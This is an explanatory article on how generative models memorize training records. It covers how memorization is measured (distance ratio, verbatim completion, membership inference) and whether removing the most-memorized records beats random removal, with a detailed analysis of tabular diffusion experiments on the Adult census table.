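# Removing the most-memorized training records versus removing records at random

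## What it means for a generative model to memorize a record

A generative model is a computer program that produces new data resembling a collection of existing data, such as text, images or the rows of a table. Each item in the collection is called a record, and fitting the program to the records is called training. Some of the program's output reproduces a training record exactly or nearly, which shows that the model has retained, or memorized, that record.

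Copying training records is a problem when they are private emails, patient histories or copyrighted books. A small share of the records accounts for much of the copying, which suggests finding the records a model memorizes most, deleting them and training again (targeted removal). But finding them takes work, and deleting any records changes the model. Targeted removal is therefore only worthwhile if it works better than deleting the same number of records picked at random (random removal).

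### How a model comes to copy

A model contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm goes through the records and adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it. A diffusion model, a common type for images and now for tables too, predicts the random noise that the algorithm has added to a record. Sampling means using the trained model to generate output. A language model generates text by appending one predicted token after another. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until an image or a table row is left.

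Neither procedure contains a penalty for copying. A diffusion model would generate only training records if its network met its training objective perfectly and its sampler made no numerical errors. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) proves this, and *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models for Tabular Data* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) carries the proof over to a tabular model. The tabular version covers a compressed encoding of each row, and turning the encoding back into a row adds some randomness. Real models probably produce new data because their limited size and training prevent them from fitting the objective perfectly.

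*A Closer Look on Memorization in Tabular Diffusion Model* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a copied table row. It comes from TabDDPM, a diffusion model for tables, trained on Adult, a table of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. One real row describes a divorced white woman of 42 with a high-school education, who works 42 hours a week in private-sector sales and earns $50,000 or less. One generated row matches it in 12 of 15 fields. It differs in three numeric fields, with an age of 55 instead of 42, a working week of 68.07 hours instead of 42, and a census weight (a statistical multiplier) of 107,841.53 instead of 108,502.

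With text, the copy can be exact. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned (trained further) Pythia-1.4B, an open language model with 1.4 billion parameters, on a million short sequences of web text. They then gave it a passage from the US Declaration of Independence that stops mid-word, at "He has excited domestic ins". The model continued with "urrections amongst us" and matched the Declaration for 50 tokens. Before the fine-tuning, it did not complete that passage word for word. Reproducing the Declaration doesn't harm anyone's privacy, and much of the other text the model completed was boilerplate such as cookie notices. The same test applied to a collection of emails would pick up signatures and disclaimers, and possibly more sensitive text.

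### The distance-ratio test

Exact matching does not suit tables and images, because their values are continuous and even a very good copy will differ somewhere in the decimals. Researchers ask instead whether a generated sample lies suspiciously close to one training record. Let $d$ be a distance between records, and let $\mathrm{NN}_1(x)$ and $\mathrm{NN}_2(x)$ be the training records nearest and second nearest to a generated sample $x$. The distance ratio is

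$$r(x) = \frac{d(x, \mathrm{NN}_1(x))}{d(x, \mathrm{NN}_2(x))}$$

and $x$ is a replica if $r(x) < 1/3$, that is, if its nearest training record is more than three times closer than the runner-up. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the intuition: a copy of one training image sits near that image and clearly farther from all the others, so the ratio comes out small.

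For images, $d$ is usually the Euclidean distance between pixel values. Tables mix numbers with categories, so Fang and colleagues (2024) defined a distance that handles both. They compute the Euclidean distance over the numerical fields, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, add 1 for every categorical field that differs, and divide the total by the number of fields.

This example applies the test to invented distances for a 15-field table like Adult. Suppose a generated row matches its nearest training row in every categorical field and has a rescaled numerical distance of 0.3 from it. The distance between them is 0.3/15 = 0.02. The second-nearest training row has a numerical distance of 0.2 but differs in one categorical field, so its distance is (0.2 + 1)/15 = 0.08. The ratio is 0.02/0.08 = 0.25, which is below 1/3, so the generated row is a replica. Now suppose the training table also held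 a row with all the same categories and a numerical distance of 0.6. That row becomes the second nearest, at 0.04, and the ratio rises to 0.5. The same generated row is no longer a replica, because the test depends on how close the second-nearest training row is as well as the nearest.

A generated row can be thirteen years off in age and still be close to its original, whereas a single differing category adds as much distance as the widest possible numerical gap. In one case from the Adult dataset, Fang and colleagues report a ratio of 0.0971, meaning the generated row was about ten times closer to one real person's row than to anyone else's.

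The memorization ratio is the share of generated samples that are replicas. In the tabular experiments, Fang and colleagues generate as many rows as the training set holds and test each one. The cutoff of 1/3 is a convention with no deeper justification, which tabular researchers borrowed from work on images. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) still uses it for images. *Smoothing the Score Function* uses a looser cutoff of 2/3, which flags an image if its nearest neighbour is 1.5 times closer than the next. On the same samples, this flags at least as many replicas as a cutoff of 1/3.

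### Word-for-word completion

The standard test of memorization in language models comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). The test splits a training sequence into a prefix and a suffix, and the model continues the prefix by greedy decoding, which means always appending the most probable next token. If the output exactly matches the suffix, the model has memorized the sequence. In the paper's toy example, the training text contains "My phone number is 555-6789", and the model produces the number when given the first four words.

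Borkar and colleagues use a prefix of 50 tokens and require the next 50 to match. In the data that Carlini, Lee and colleagues examined, 50 tokens came to about 25 words, which is longer than a typical English sentence. A match by chance is therefore unlikely for ordinary prose, though quite possible for a run of consecutive numbers. To measure how much text a model can complete without having memorized it, Carlini, Lee and colleagues gave the same prompts to a model trained on the text and to GPT-2, a model of similar size trained on a different dataset. The model trained on the text completed about 40% of them, and GPT-2 completed about 6%. To count only memorization caused by fine-tuning, Borkar and colleagues exclude every sequence that the model could already complete before fine-tuning.

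The memorization rate is the share of training sequences that a model completes in this way, and it depends heavily on the prompt. The largest model in the 2022 study completed 33% of the test sequences when given 50 tokens of prefix and 65% when given 450. Both figures are high because the researchers deliberately over-sampled text that recurs many times in the training data. A rate measured at 50 tokens is therefore a lower bound. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) uses 32 tokens of prefix and 32 of suffix, so its percentages are not directly comparable with results at 50. Text placed before the prefix can also matter. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) separates sequences that a model completes whatever comes before them from sequences near the threshold, where the surrounding text determines whether the model completes them.

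### Membership inference

A model can reveal that a record was in its training data without reproducing it. Membership inference is an attack that uses a model's behaviour on a record to infer whether the record was in the training set. If the training set is a register of patients with one disease, an attacker who correctly infers that a person's record was in it learns that the person has the disease.

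*The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) uses an attack called LiRA. The attacker trains many models, some with a given record and some without it, and measures how confident the models in each group are on that record. The attacker then checks which group the target model's confidence resembles more. The target models were image classifiers, which label pictures and don't generate anything, so the two tests for copying described above do not apply to them.

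Two rates measure an attack's success. The true-positive rate is the share of training records that the attacker correctly labels as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of outside records that the attacker wrongly labels as members. Random guessing makes the two equal. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small photographs, LiRA reached a true-positive rate of 1.5% at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, which is 150 times better than guessing. With 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, the attacker would correctly identify about 375 members and wrongly flag two or three non-members, so nearly every flagged record would be a real member.

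Researchers fix the false-positive rate at a very low value before they report how well a membership inference attack works. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) argued for this practice and showed that averages can hide an attack's failure at low false-positive rates. One older attack identified no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. *LeakBoost* (2026) treats reporting at low false-positive rates as the convention.

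### What the percentages count

| Measurement | What it counts | Percentage reported |
|---|---|---|
| Distance-ratio test | Generated samples | Share that are replicas (memorization ratio) |
| Word-for-word completion | Training sequences | Share completed exactly (memorization rate) |
| Membership inference | Guesses about records | Share of members identified, at a fixed share of false alarms |

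TabDDPM's memorization ratio on Adult was about 31%. Qwen-2.5 1.5B, another open language model, had a memorization rate of 3.72% after Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned it on computer code. These figures do not show that the tabular model memorized more. A thousand replicas may all be copies of the same five rows, so the 31% does not mean that 31% of the people in the table were copied. *Early Signatures of Memorization* makes this point about its own measure, which does not count how many distinct training images were copied.

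Measures of memorization can disagree about which records are memorized. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (2021) compared a nearest-neighbour score with a score for how much the model relied on each record's presence in the training set, and found no strong correlation. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) states that memorization "has no unique operational definition". Comparisons are safest within one study, where the model, the data and the test stay fixed and only the deleted records change.

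### Full data, random removal, targeted removal

The usual experiment has three arms. Researchers first train a model on the full data and measure memorization. They then give every record a memorization score, delete the highest-scoring records (for example, the top 10%), retrain with the same settings and measure again. Finally, they return to the full data, delete the same share of records at random, retrain and measure a third time. Retraining is necessary because deleting a record from the dataset doesn't change the parameters of a model that has already been trained.

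Removing records at random serves as a control, because every deletion also shrinks the training set, and size affects memorization on its own. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes how image models produce near-perfect copies of their training data when they are very large relative to it. In their 2024 paper on tabular data, Fang and colleagues trained a diffusion model on random subsets of four tables, ranging from 0.1% of the rows to all of them, and the smallest subsets consistently gave the highest memorization ratios. Memorization rose noticeably on Shoppers, a table of online shopping sessions, when the training set was cut to 10% of the rows, but on Magic the effect became prominent only at 0.1%.

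When Fang and colleagues deleted a random 10% of Adult in their 2025 experiment, the memorization ratio fell from 31.33% to 26.35%, although those earlier results suggest it would stay the same or rise slightly. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of the drop. Neither the size nor the direction of the effect could safely be assumed in advance, and without a random arm, researchers would have attributed the whole drop after targeted deletion to their choice of records.

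In other settings, removing records at random has little effect. Borkar and colleagues removed a random 10% of the fine-tuning data for five datasets, and the memorization rate changed by 7% or less of its original value. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues deleted 5,000 random images from CIFAR-10, and membership inference succeeded almost exactly as often as before, so they could rule out the smaller dataset as the explanation for what happened when they instead deleted the 5,000 most exposed images.

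### Absolute and relative reductions

The absolute reduction in memorization is the difference between the starting and final percentages, in percentage points. The relative reduction is that difference divided by the starting percentage. When Fang and colleagues deleted the most-memorized 10% of the Adult dataset, the memorization ratio fell from 31.33% to 19.35%, an absolute reduction of 11.98 points and a relative reduction of 38%.

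Relative and absolute reductions can look very different when the starting value is small. On FineWeb, a collection of web text, Borkar and colleagues brought the memorization rate from 0.039% to zero by removing the 1% of sequences with the highest scores. That is a relative reduction of 100% and an absolute reduction of 0.039 percentage points, or about 390 sequences in a million. The relative figure is the one that matters if those 390 sequences contain someone's medical details, but the absolute figure is more informative for judging how much a model copies overall.

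Both figures also depend on the baseline. Papers tend to report the reduction from the full-data model, as with the 38% for Adult. But random removal alone lowered the ratio by 4.98 points, a relative reduction of 16%. Compared with random removal, targeted removal lowered the ratio from 26.35% to 19.35%, so choosing which records to remove accounts for 7 points, a relative reduction of 27%.

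## How the most-memorized records are found

Targeted removal needs a memorization score for every record. Researchers can compute the scores after training, partway through it, or before the model trains on the records. Scoring early saves time and may avoid training on sensitive records, but an early score is a prediction and can be wrong.

### Counting replicas after training

The most direct score is the number of replicas of each record. Given a set $G$ of generated samples, the count for training record $x_i$ is

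$$c_i = \#\{x \in G : \mathrm{NN}_1(x) = x_i \ \text{and}\ r(x) < 1/3\}$$

The replicas of a training record $x_i$ are the generated samples that have $x_i$ as their nearest training record and a distance ratio below 1/3. When Fang and colleagues counted replicas for TabDDPM, most training records had few or none, while a small number had many. They sorted the records by replica count and marked the top 5%, 10% and 20% as candidates for removal.

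Training the model takes almost all the time. On Adult, one training run took about 63 minutes, while one round of the similar distance calculations used in DynamicCut (described below) took about 8 seconds.

The count is noisy if the researcher generates too few samples. Adult's training split has 28,943 rows. At a memorization ratio of 31.33%, generating that many samples yields about 9,070 replicas, or fewer than one for every three rows. Even if the model copied every row equally often, some rows would get two or three replicas by chance. Generating several times as many samples would help to separate those rows from the ones that the model does copy more often.

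Duplicated rows are a bigger problem. If a row appears twice in the training table, a near copy of it is equally close to both, so the ratio is 1 and the copy does not count as a replica. Removing duplicates before computing the score avoids this.

For a language model, the equivalent is to fine-tune it and run the word-for-word completion test on every training sequence, which gives a yes or no for each sequence instead of a count.

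### Leaving records out and training again

Another way to score a record is to ask how much the model depends on having seen it. Gerrit van den Burg and Christopher Williams define such a score in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*. It is the drop in a record's log-probability when the training set $D$ no longer contains it:

$$M_i = \log P(x_i \mid D) - \log P(x_i \mid D \setminus \{x_i\})$$

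Here $P$ is the probability density that the model assigns to the record, averaged over several training runs because each run starts from different random parameters. A score of 0 means that training on the record doesn't change that density, and a score of 10 means that it multiplies that density by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

Computing memorization scores exactly would require at least one extra training run per record, and one of the datasets Van den Burg and Williams use, the celebrity photographs of CelebA, has 162,770 training images. They therefore split the data into ten parts, train ten models that each leave out one part, and repeat this with ten random splits. That makes 100 training runs, which is still a lot for a large model. Each record is in the training set of 90 models and missing from 10, and its score compares the average probability that the two groups of models assign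 to it.

They tested the score on variational autoencoders, which compress each record into a short code and learn to reconstruct it. On CIFAR-10, scores ran from about −180 to 900, with a median of 97. Some of the highest-scoring images look odd, but others look ordinary. Searching for records with a low probability under the finished model would miss many of the most memorized ones. On CelebA, more than half of the top-scoring 5% had log-probabilities in the central range that covers 90% of all images. In a set of handwritten digits, one image had a log-probability of about −178 when the model had not trained on it and −97 when it had. Because −97 is about average for that digit, the finished model alone cannot be used to tell that this image depended so heavily on being in the training set.

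The score works only for models that assign probabilities to records, which excludes generative adversarial networks (models that learn by trying to fool a second network). A record with an exact duplicate also scores low, since the other copy usually stays in the training set. Van den Burg and Williams suggest using the score to choose records for pruning, but it correlates only weakly with their nearest-neighbour score, so it might not choose the records with the most replicas.

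### Scoring records during training with DynamicCut

Fang and colleagues propose DynamicCut, a method for tabular models that scores records early in training. They tracked TabDDPM throughout training and found that it starts copying the most-memorized 5% of rows slightly earlier than the rest. The strength of the early copying is a clearer signal than its timing, since copying of the most-memorized 10% spikes sharply in the first part of training.

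They measure this strength with a quantity called Mem-AUC:

$$\text{Mem-AUC}(x_i) = \int_0^1 \Pr\left[\,r(x) < \tau \mid \mathrm{NN}_1(x) = x_i\,\right] d\tau$$

Among the generated samples whose nearest training row is $x_i$, the formula takes the share with a distance ratio below a cutoff $\tau$ and averages that share over all cutoffs. Because the ratio lies between 0 and 1, the integral equals 1 minus the average ratio. Suppose three generated rows have $x_i$ as their nearest training row, with ratios of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. The average ratio is 0.4, so the Mem-AUC is 0.6, while the replica count would be 2.

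The algorithm has four steps:

1. Train the model on all the data for a warm-up period, such as 600 epochs. Every 10 epochs, generate samples and compute the Mem-AUC of each training record.
2. For each record, average the highest 10% of its values. With 60 values, that means the top 6.
3. Rank the records by this average and delete the top 10%.
4. Train a new model on the remaining records.

Averaging only the highest values keeps a short spike from being averaged out by many low values. Fang and colleagues also tried averaging all the values and using only the highest one, but both reduced memorization less.

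To check whether early behaviour predicts final memorization, Fang and colleagues trained classifiers on labels from the warm-up period. They report an AUC of 73.78% on Default (a table of 30,000 credit-card clients in Taiwan), 76.52% on Adult and 80.14% on Shoppers. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen high-memorization record ranks above a randomly chosen other record, so guessing gives 50%. These figures are well above chance, but they still allow many mistakes in picking the top records. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 76.52% would mean that the top 10% by early score contained only about a third of the true top 10%.

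The monitoring took 200 seconds on Shoppers, 240 on Default and 400 on Adult, which added 5.6% to 10.6% to the normal training time of 60 to 65 minutes. Fang and colleagues report 5.3% to 9.6% because they divide by the total time, including the monitoring. Neither range includes the second training run, which every form of targeted removal needs. Monitoring saves time compared with a replica count because the first run can stop after the warm-up.

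The best warm-up length differs between datasets, and a poor choice can lose most of the reduction in memorization. Fang and colleagues tested several lengths with DynamicCutMix, which combines DynamicCut with TabCutMix, their earlier method of swapping fields between training rows of the same class. Lengthening the warm-up from 600 to 800 epochs on Default shrank the relative reduction in memorization from 18.3% to 1.2%. On Shoppers, going from 2,000 to 2,200 epochs shrank it from 22.7% to 5.4%. TabCutMix alone, without any deletion, achieved 13.3% on Default and 18.5% on Shoppers, so it did better than the combination with the longer warm-ups. Results varied by two or three percentage points between runs in some settings, so the exact size of the decline is uncertain, but such a large drop on Shoppers from only 10% more epochs is still surprising. The default warm-up was the shortest one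 tested on each dataset, so an even shorter one might work better.

**Transfer between model types.** Scores from one type of model could save work if they also applied to others. Fang and colleagues used scores from TabDDPM to delete records before training two other models for tables, CTGAN (a generative adversarial network) and TVAE (a variational autoencoder). They again used DynamicCutMix, so the fair comparison is with TabCutMix alone.

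| Dataset and model | TabCutMix alone | With the model's own scores | With TabDDPM's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, CTGAN | 8.7% | 23.8% | 9.1% |
| Adult, TVAE | 4.5% | 15.2% | 6.8% |
| Shoppers, CTGAN | 3.7% | 5.5% | 6.2% |
| Shoppers, TVAE | 10.2% | 12.4% | 14.8% |
| Default, CTGAN | −0.3% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Default, TVAE | 4.7% | 5.2% | 4.0% |

The percentages are relative reductions in the memorization ratio. Most of the reduction in the last column also appears without deleting any records, though Fang and colleagues describe the transfer as strong. TabDDPM's scores added 2 to 5 points on Shoppers and almost nothing for CTGAN on Adult, where CTGAN's own scores added 15. Scores from one model type seem to be somewhat informative for another, but a model's own scores are clearly better on Adult.

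### Forget events and loss curvature

Monitoring Mem-AUC requires generating samples repeatedly. Two other signals avoid this by using only the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a record.

Patel and Shanbhag (2025), in *Data Cartography for Detecting Memorization Hotspots and Guiding Data Interventions*, count forget events, in which a record's loss is below a threshold $\varepsilon$ after one epoch and above it after the next. A record's memorization score is its number of forget events divided by the number of transitions between epochs. Scoring takes very little computation, only one loss per record per epoch and a sort at the end. The idea has some support from tabular models, where Fang and colleagues found that the most-memorized rows switch between copied and not copied more often than other rows.

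A record that the model learns in the first epoch and never forgets scores zero, even though it may be the most strongly memorized. The tests are also small. In one, Patel and Shanbhag planted unique strings in the training text of a small language model and made them harder to extract by pruning the top-scoring 5% of examples. In another, they trained GPT-2 for three epochs, which have two transitions between them. At most one of these can be a forget event, so every record scores either 0 or 1/2. Those scores can split the data into two groups but can't identify the top 1% or 10%.

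The other signal is loss curvature, which Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, tested on image models. It measures how sharply the loss bends as the pixels of an image change:

$$\mathrm{Curv}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \nabla_x^2\, \ell(\phi, x) \rVert_F^2\right]$$

Here $\ell(\phi, x)$ is the loss of a model with parameters $\phi$ on image $x$. The formula sums the squares of all the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, then averages over training runs. Intuitively, the loss is low at a memorized image and rises steeply around it.

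Sule and colleagues trained diffusion models on sets of 128 to 4,096 ImageNet photographs and on 128 or 10,240 CelebA faces. Average curvature over the training images rose with the memorization ratio. On CelebA, average curvature over images outside the training set began to diverge from the training average just as memorization accelerated. Curvature can therefore help show when a model as a whole is memorizing, without the 10,000 generated samples that the researchers needed for the memorization ratio.

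When memorization began, the images the model copied had higher curvature than those it had not copied. But once the model was reproducing every training image, some more often than others, an image's curvature did not predict how often the model copied it, so curvature does not work for ranking individual images.

Sule and colleagues then turned to a leave-out score like the one above and proved an upper bound on how much an image's loss changes when the image is removed from the training set. The bound's main image-dependent term is $\tfrac{3}{2}\kappa_i d_i^2$, where $d_i$ is the distance to the nearest other training image and $\kappa_i$ is the curvature at the image in a model trained without it. An isolated image in a sharply curved region could therefore have a large effect, but the bound doesn't show that it does. Computing $\kappa_i$ also requires training a model without the image,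 which a score designed to save compute should avoid. They call the bound a plausibility argument because it rests on a long list of assumptions. In a test that left out the ten most-memorized images together, curvature roughly followed the change in loss through most of training, but not once the models had heavily overfitted.

### Predicting memorization before training

Before fine-tuning a language model, Borkar and colleagues try to predict which of the fine-tuning sequences it will memorize. They compute six features from each sequence and the base model (the model before fine-tuning). In the formulas, $\ell_t$ is the loss on token $t$ (the negative log of the probability that the model gives it), $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $L$ is the average loss on the 50 tokens after the 50-token prefix, which the completion test also checks.

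| Feature | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| zlib entropy | Size after compression with the program zlib | How repetitive the text is |
| Perplexity | $\exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \ell_t\right)$ | How surprising the text is to the base model |
| Loss variance | $\mathrm{Var}_t[\ell_t]$ | How unevenly the surprise is spread |
| Gradient norm | $\lVert \nabla_\theta L \rVert_2$ | How strongly the text pulls on the parameters |
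| Absolute loss change | $\Delta L = L(\theta) - L(\theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L)$ | How much one training step on the text helps |
| Relative loss change | $\Delta L / L(\theta)$ | The same improvement as a share of the starting loss |

For the last two, the researchers take a single training step on one sequence, with a step size $\eta$ of 0.00002, and measure the new loss. They then discard the update, so that every step starts from the same base model.

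A classifier then combines the features into one risk score. Its training labels come from one complete fine-tuning run. Borkar and colleagues fine-tune a model on a million sequences, test which ones the model completes word for word, and train the classifier on the results. They remove near-duplicates from the classifier's training data so that it can't succeed just by detecting repetition. Once trained, the classifier can score new data without a model being fine-tuned on it.

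They evaluated the classifier on a second million sequences from each source, with duplicates left in. The main measure is recall, the share of all memorized sequences that fall within the top-ranked part of the data. These are the results for Qwen-2.5 1.5B:

| Dataset | Classifier, top 1% | Perplexity alone, top 1% | Perfect ranking, top 1% | Classifier, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (web text) | 99.2% | 87.3% | 100% | 99.6% |
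| PG-19 (books) | 85.4% | 69.4% | 100% | 95.5% |
| OpenWebMath (mathematics) | 71.5% | 50.9% | 100% | 96.7% |
| The Stack (computer code) | 29.3% | 24.2% | about 50% | 86.0% |
| WildChat (chatbot conversations) | 9.0% | 7.7% | about 22% | 37.1% |

The model memorized 41.8% of the 10,000 WildChat sequences that the classifier ranked highest. Those 4,180 sequences were 9.0% of all the memorized ones, so there were about 46,000 in total, and even a perfect ranking could fit no more than 22% of them in its top 10,000. The 9% is therefore less bad than it looks next to FineWeb's 99%, though it is still less than half of what was possible. On FineWeb, nearly all the memorized sequences are in the top 1%, but they make up only 2.4% of it, so removing the whole top 1% would mostly delete text the model had not memorized.

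Perplexity is the obvious alternative, because it needs neither labels nor a classifier. Across five datasets and three models (Qwen, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2 1B), the classifier had higher recall in the top 1% in 14 of 15 comparisons. The exception was Pythia on WildChat, with 7.2% for the classifier and 7.3% for perplexity. The margin was largest on OpenWebMath, where recall for Pythia was 39.1% with perplexity and 73.5% with the classifier. On FineWeb, perplexity alone found 87% to 89% of the memorized sequences, which could reasonably be enough for someone without a labelled run. Even the sequences the classifier ranks highest may not be memorized. With Llama on OpenWebMath, its top 0.1% contained none of the memorized sequences, but its top 0.5% contained 41% of them.

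The features work because memorized sequences tend to be ones that the base model learns quickly. On The Stack, OpenWebMath, FineWeb and PG-19, 39% to 78% of memorized sequences improved unusually fast after one training step compared with sequences that had a similar starting loss, and at most 10% improved unusually slowly. On WildChat, 21% to 26% improved unusually slowly, which may be why its memorized sequences are harder to pick out.

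Repetition within the fine-tuning data also helps predict which records are memorized. Borkar and colleagues compared memorized sequences with others that were equally easy for the base model to learn, and the memorized ones usually shared far more eight-token phrases with the rest of the data. In a separate test that kept the duplicates, they predicted memorization on WildChat from compressibility and duplicate counts alone, with an AUC of about 0.95 for all three models, well above the loss or gradient features. For chat logs, counting duplicates looks like the best first step.

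The classifier transfers well between datasets and models. With Pythia, a classifier trained on one dataset and tested on another had an average AUC of 0.961, excluding tests on WildChat, where the AUC ranged from 0.765 to 0.849. When the classifier was trained on one of Pythia, Qwen and Llama and tested on another, the average AUC was 0.924, compared with 0.964 when the model stayed the same.

Predicting what a large model memorizes from what a small one memorizes is harder. A classifier trained on memorization labels from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted memorization in the 14-billion-parameter model with an AUC of 0.965 on FineWeb but only 0.734 on WildChat. The larger model memorized 93% to 95% of what the smaller one did, plus many sequences that the smaller one didn't. When the classifier selects a fixed share of sequences, recall also falls as the target model gets larger,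 even if the labels come from a model of the same size as the target. On The Stack, recall in the top 1% of sequences fell from 29.5% for the smallest Qwen model to 8.8% for the largest, partly because there were more memorized sequences to find.

Across the whole study, Borkar and colleagues used about 1,100 GPU hours to compute features, mostly for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, and about 370 for fine-tuning and memorization tests. The features take a lot of computing because each sequence needs its own training step and a second loss measurement. Prediction may therefore not save any computing time for someone with a single dataset, who could instead fine-tune once, test every sequence and delete the ones the model completes. Prediction makes more sense when policy or law forbids training on the sensitive data even temporarily, or when a small model's labels can replace a compute-intensive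 run of a large one.

### Why a count made after training selects better

A replica count made after full training measures copying directly instead of predicting it from an indirect signal, and it uses the same test later used to judge whether removal worked. If one model copied a record often, the next model trained with the same settings probably would too. The count still varies somewhat by chance, because of sampling and the random start of training.

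An early score depends on such a step, and the model keeps changing after the warm-up. The most-memorized rows are also the least stable, since the model may copy one of them at one epoch, stop, and start again later. Mem-AUC also measures how close the copies are, not how many there are. A row with a single copy at a ratio of 0.05 has a Mem-AUC of 0.95, while a row with fifty copies at 0.3 has a Mem-AUC of 0.7. DynamicCut would delete the first row sooner, even though the second contributes fifty replicas to the memorization ratio and the first contributes one.

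The difference in accuracy is large in practice. On Adult, deleting the 10% of records with the highest early scores lowered Fang and colleagues' memorization ratio by 14%, compared with 38% when the final replica count was used and 16% when records were removed at random. The language model Qwen memorized about 20,000 of the second million sequences from The Stack. A completion test after fine-tuning identifies exactly those sequences, while the classifier has to flag 100,000 to include 86% of them.

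The score has to match the harm in question, so waiting until the end of training to compute it is not enough by itself. The leave-out score also uses finished models, a hundred of them, but it measures dependence on a record instead of copying. It would be a more natural choice for defending against membership inference, where attacks such as LiRA also compare models trained with and without a record.

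## Targeted and random removal compared in models of tabular data

The direct comparison of targeted and random removal for tabular data is a 2025 experiment by Fang and colleagues, using TabDDPM and the Adult census table. They ranked the 28,943 training rows by replica count and compared the two methods at 5%, 10% and 20% of the rows, or about 1,450, 2,890 and 5,790 people.

### The results on Adult

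The table gives the memorization ratio after each deletion, with the relative change from the full-data ratio of 31.33% in brackets. The last column compares targeted and random removal at the same size.

| Rows removed | Random removal | Targeted removal | Targeted relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31.82% (+1.6%) | 26.12% (−16.6%) | −17.9% |
| 10% | 26.35% (−15.9%) | 19.35% (−38.2%) | −26.6% |
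| 20% | 27.63% (−11.8%) | 19.86% (−36.6%) | −28.1% |

Targeted removal gave a lower ratio than random removal at all three sizes, by 5.7, 7.0 and 7.8 percentage points. Deleting the most-memorized 10% cut the ratio by more than a third. Deleting 20% did no better than deleting 10% with either method.

A skewed replica count would not have been enough to show that TabDDPM favours certain rows. Even if the model were equally likely to copy every row of Adult, chance would spread the roughly 9,070 replicas in a batch unevenly. About 73% of the training rows would have no replica, 23% would have one and 4% would have two or more. The 10% of rows with the most replicas would then account for about 46% of the total.

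On Adult, targeted and random removal gave different results, so at least some of the rows with high counts must be rows that TabDDPM really is more likely to copy. If it copied all rows equally readily, the retrained model would copy the remaining rows just as readily whichever rows were deleted, and the two results would be about the same.

Fang and colleagues rank the rows by applying the distance-ratio test to the first model's output, then measure the result by applying the same test to the retrained model's output, so the method isn't circular. Noise in the counts can put some rows in the top 10% by luck, and deleting those rows is wasted, which makes targeted removal look worse than it could be.

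Part of the drop is automatic, though, because a generated row counts as a replica only if it copies a row in the training set, so a deleted row can't have replicas. Suppose a generated row lies at invented distances of 0.02, 0.09 and 0.10 from its three nearest training rows. The ratio of the two smallest distances is 0.02/0.09 = 0.22, which makes it a replica. If the nearest row is deleted and the new model generates the same output, the ratio becomes 0.09/0.10 = 0.9 and the output no longer counts as a replica. This is a fair way to count, since the new model never saw the deleted row, but it means that a drop in replicas doesn't show that the model copies its remaining rows less often.

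The cutoff of 1/3 is arbitrary, but the result probably doesn't depend on it. Fang and colleagues (2024) also computed memorization ratios with cutoffs of 1/2 and 1/4, and the ratios from all three cutoffs were highly correlated.

### The noise in the random arm

None of these ratios has an error bar, and the random-removal results suggest that they are noisy. Removing 5% of the rows at random raised the ratio by half a point, removing 10% lowered it by five points, and removing 20% lowered it by 3.7. A steady effect of deleting rows would probably not produce this sequence.

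The drop at 10% is also the opposite of the usual pattern, in which models trained on less data copy more. In *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory* (2026), a model trained to fill in hidden parts of images generated a larger share of copies when its training set was smaller, both by the distance-ratio test and by a test that counts matching image tokens. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) also found lower memorization ratios with more training samples, in experiments on simulated data and on CIFAR-10.

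Neither finding shows what happens when a table loses only a tenth of its rows. The smallest cut Fang and colleagues tried in 2024 left half of the rows. They made those cuts with another tabular diffusion model, TabSyn, because it trained more stably than TabDDPM. On the Adult and Default datasets, TabSyn's memorization ratio stabilized after about 500 epochs, while TabDDPM's kept fluctuating for up to 4,000.

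TabDDPM's memorization ratio fell by five points when Fang and colleagues deleted a random 10% of the rows. Variation between training runs fits the results better than an unlucky draw or shorter training, given how much TabDDPM fluctuates. A random tenth of the rows should hold very close to a tenth of the replicas, unless a handful of rows had hundreds of copies each. Shorter training could lower the ratio, because fewer rows mean fewer parameter updates if the number of epochs stays fixed, and the ratio generally rises with training until it levels off. But then removing 20% should have lowered the ratio more than removing 10% did, and removing 5% should have lowered it a little.

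The random arm gives a rough idea of how large that variation could be. If the number of deleted rows made no difference, the three random ratios would differ only by chance, and their standard deviation is 2.9 points. If every ratio in the table carries that much noise, the average gap between the arms, 6.8 points, has a standard error of about 2.3 and is almost three standard errors from zero. A real advantage for targeted removal is therefore likely, but its size is much less certain. The gap at 10% is 7.0 points when measured against the random result at 10%, and 9.3 points when measured against the average of the three random results (28.6%).

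The advantage could also be specific to Adult. Fang and colleagues found in 2024 that memorization depended more on the table than on the choice between TabSyn and TabDDPM. TabSyn's memorization ratio reached about 80% on Magic and settled at about 20% on Default. On a table like Magic, where most of the output consists of replicas, the copying probably involves many more rows, so deleting a tenth of the rows might achieve much less. A random-removal arm on a second table would be more informative than further deletion sizes on Adult.

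### DynamicCut's reductions

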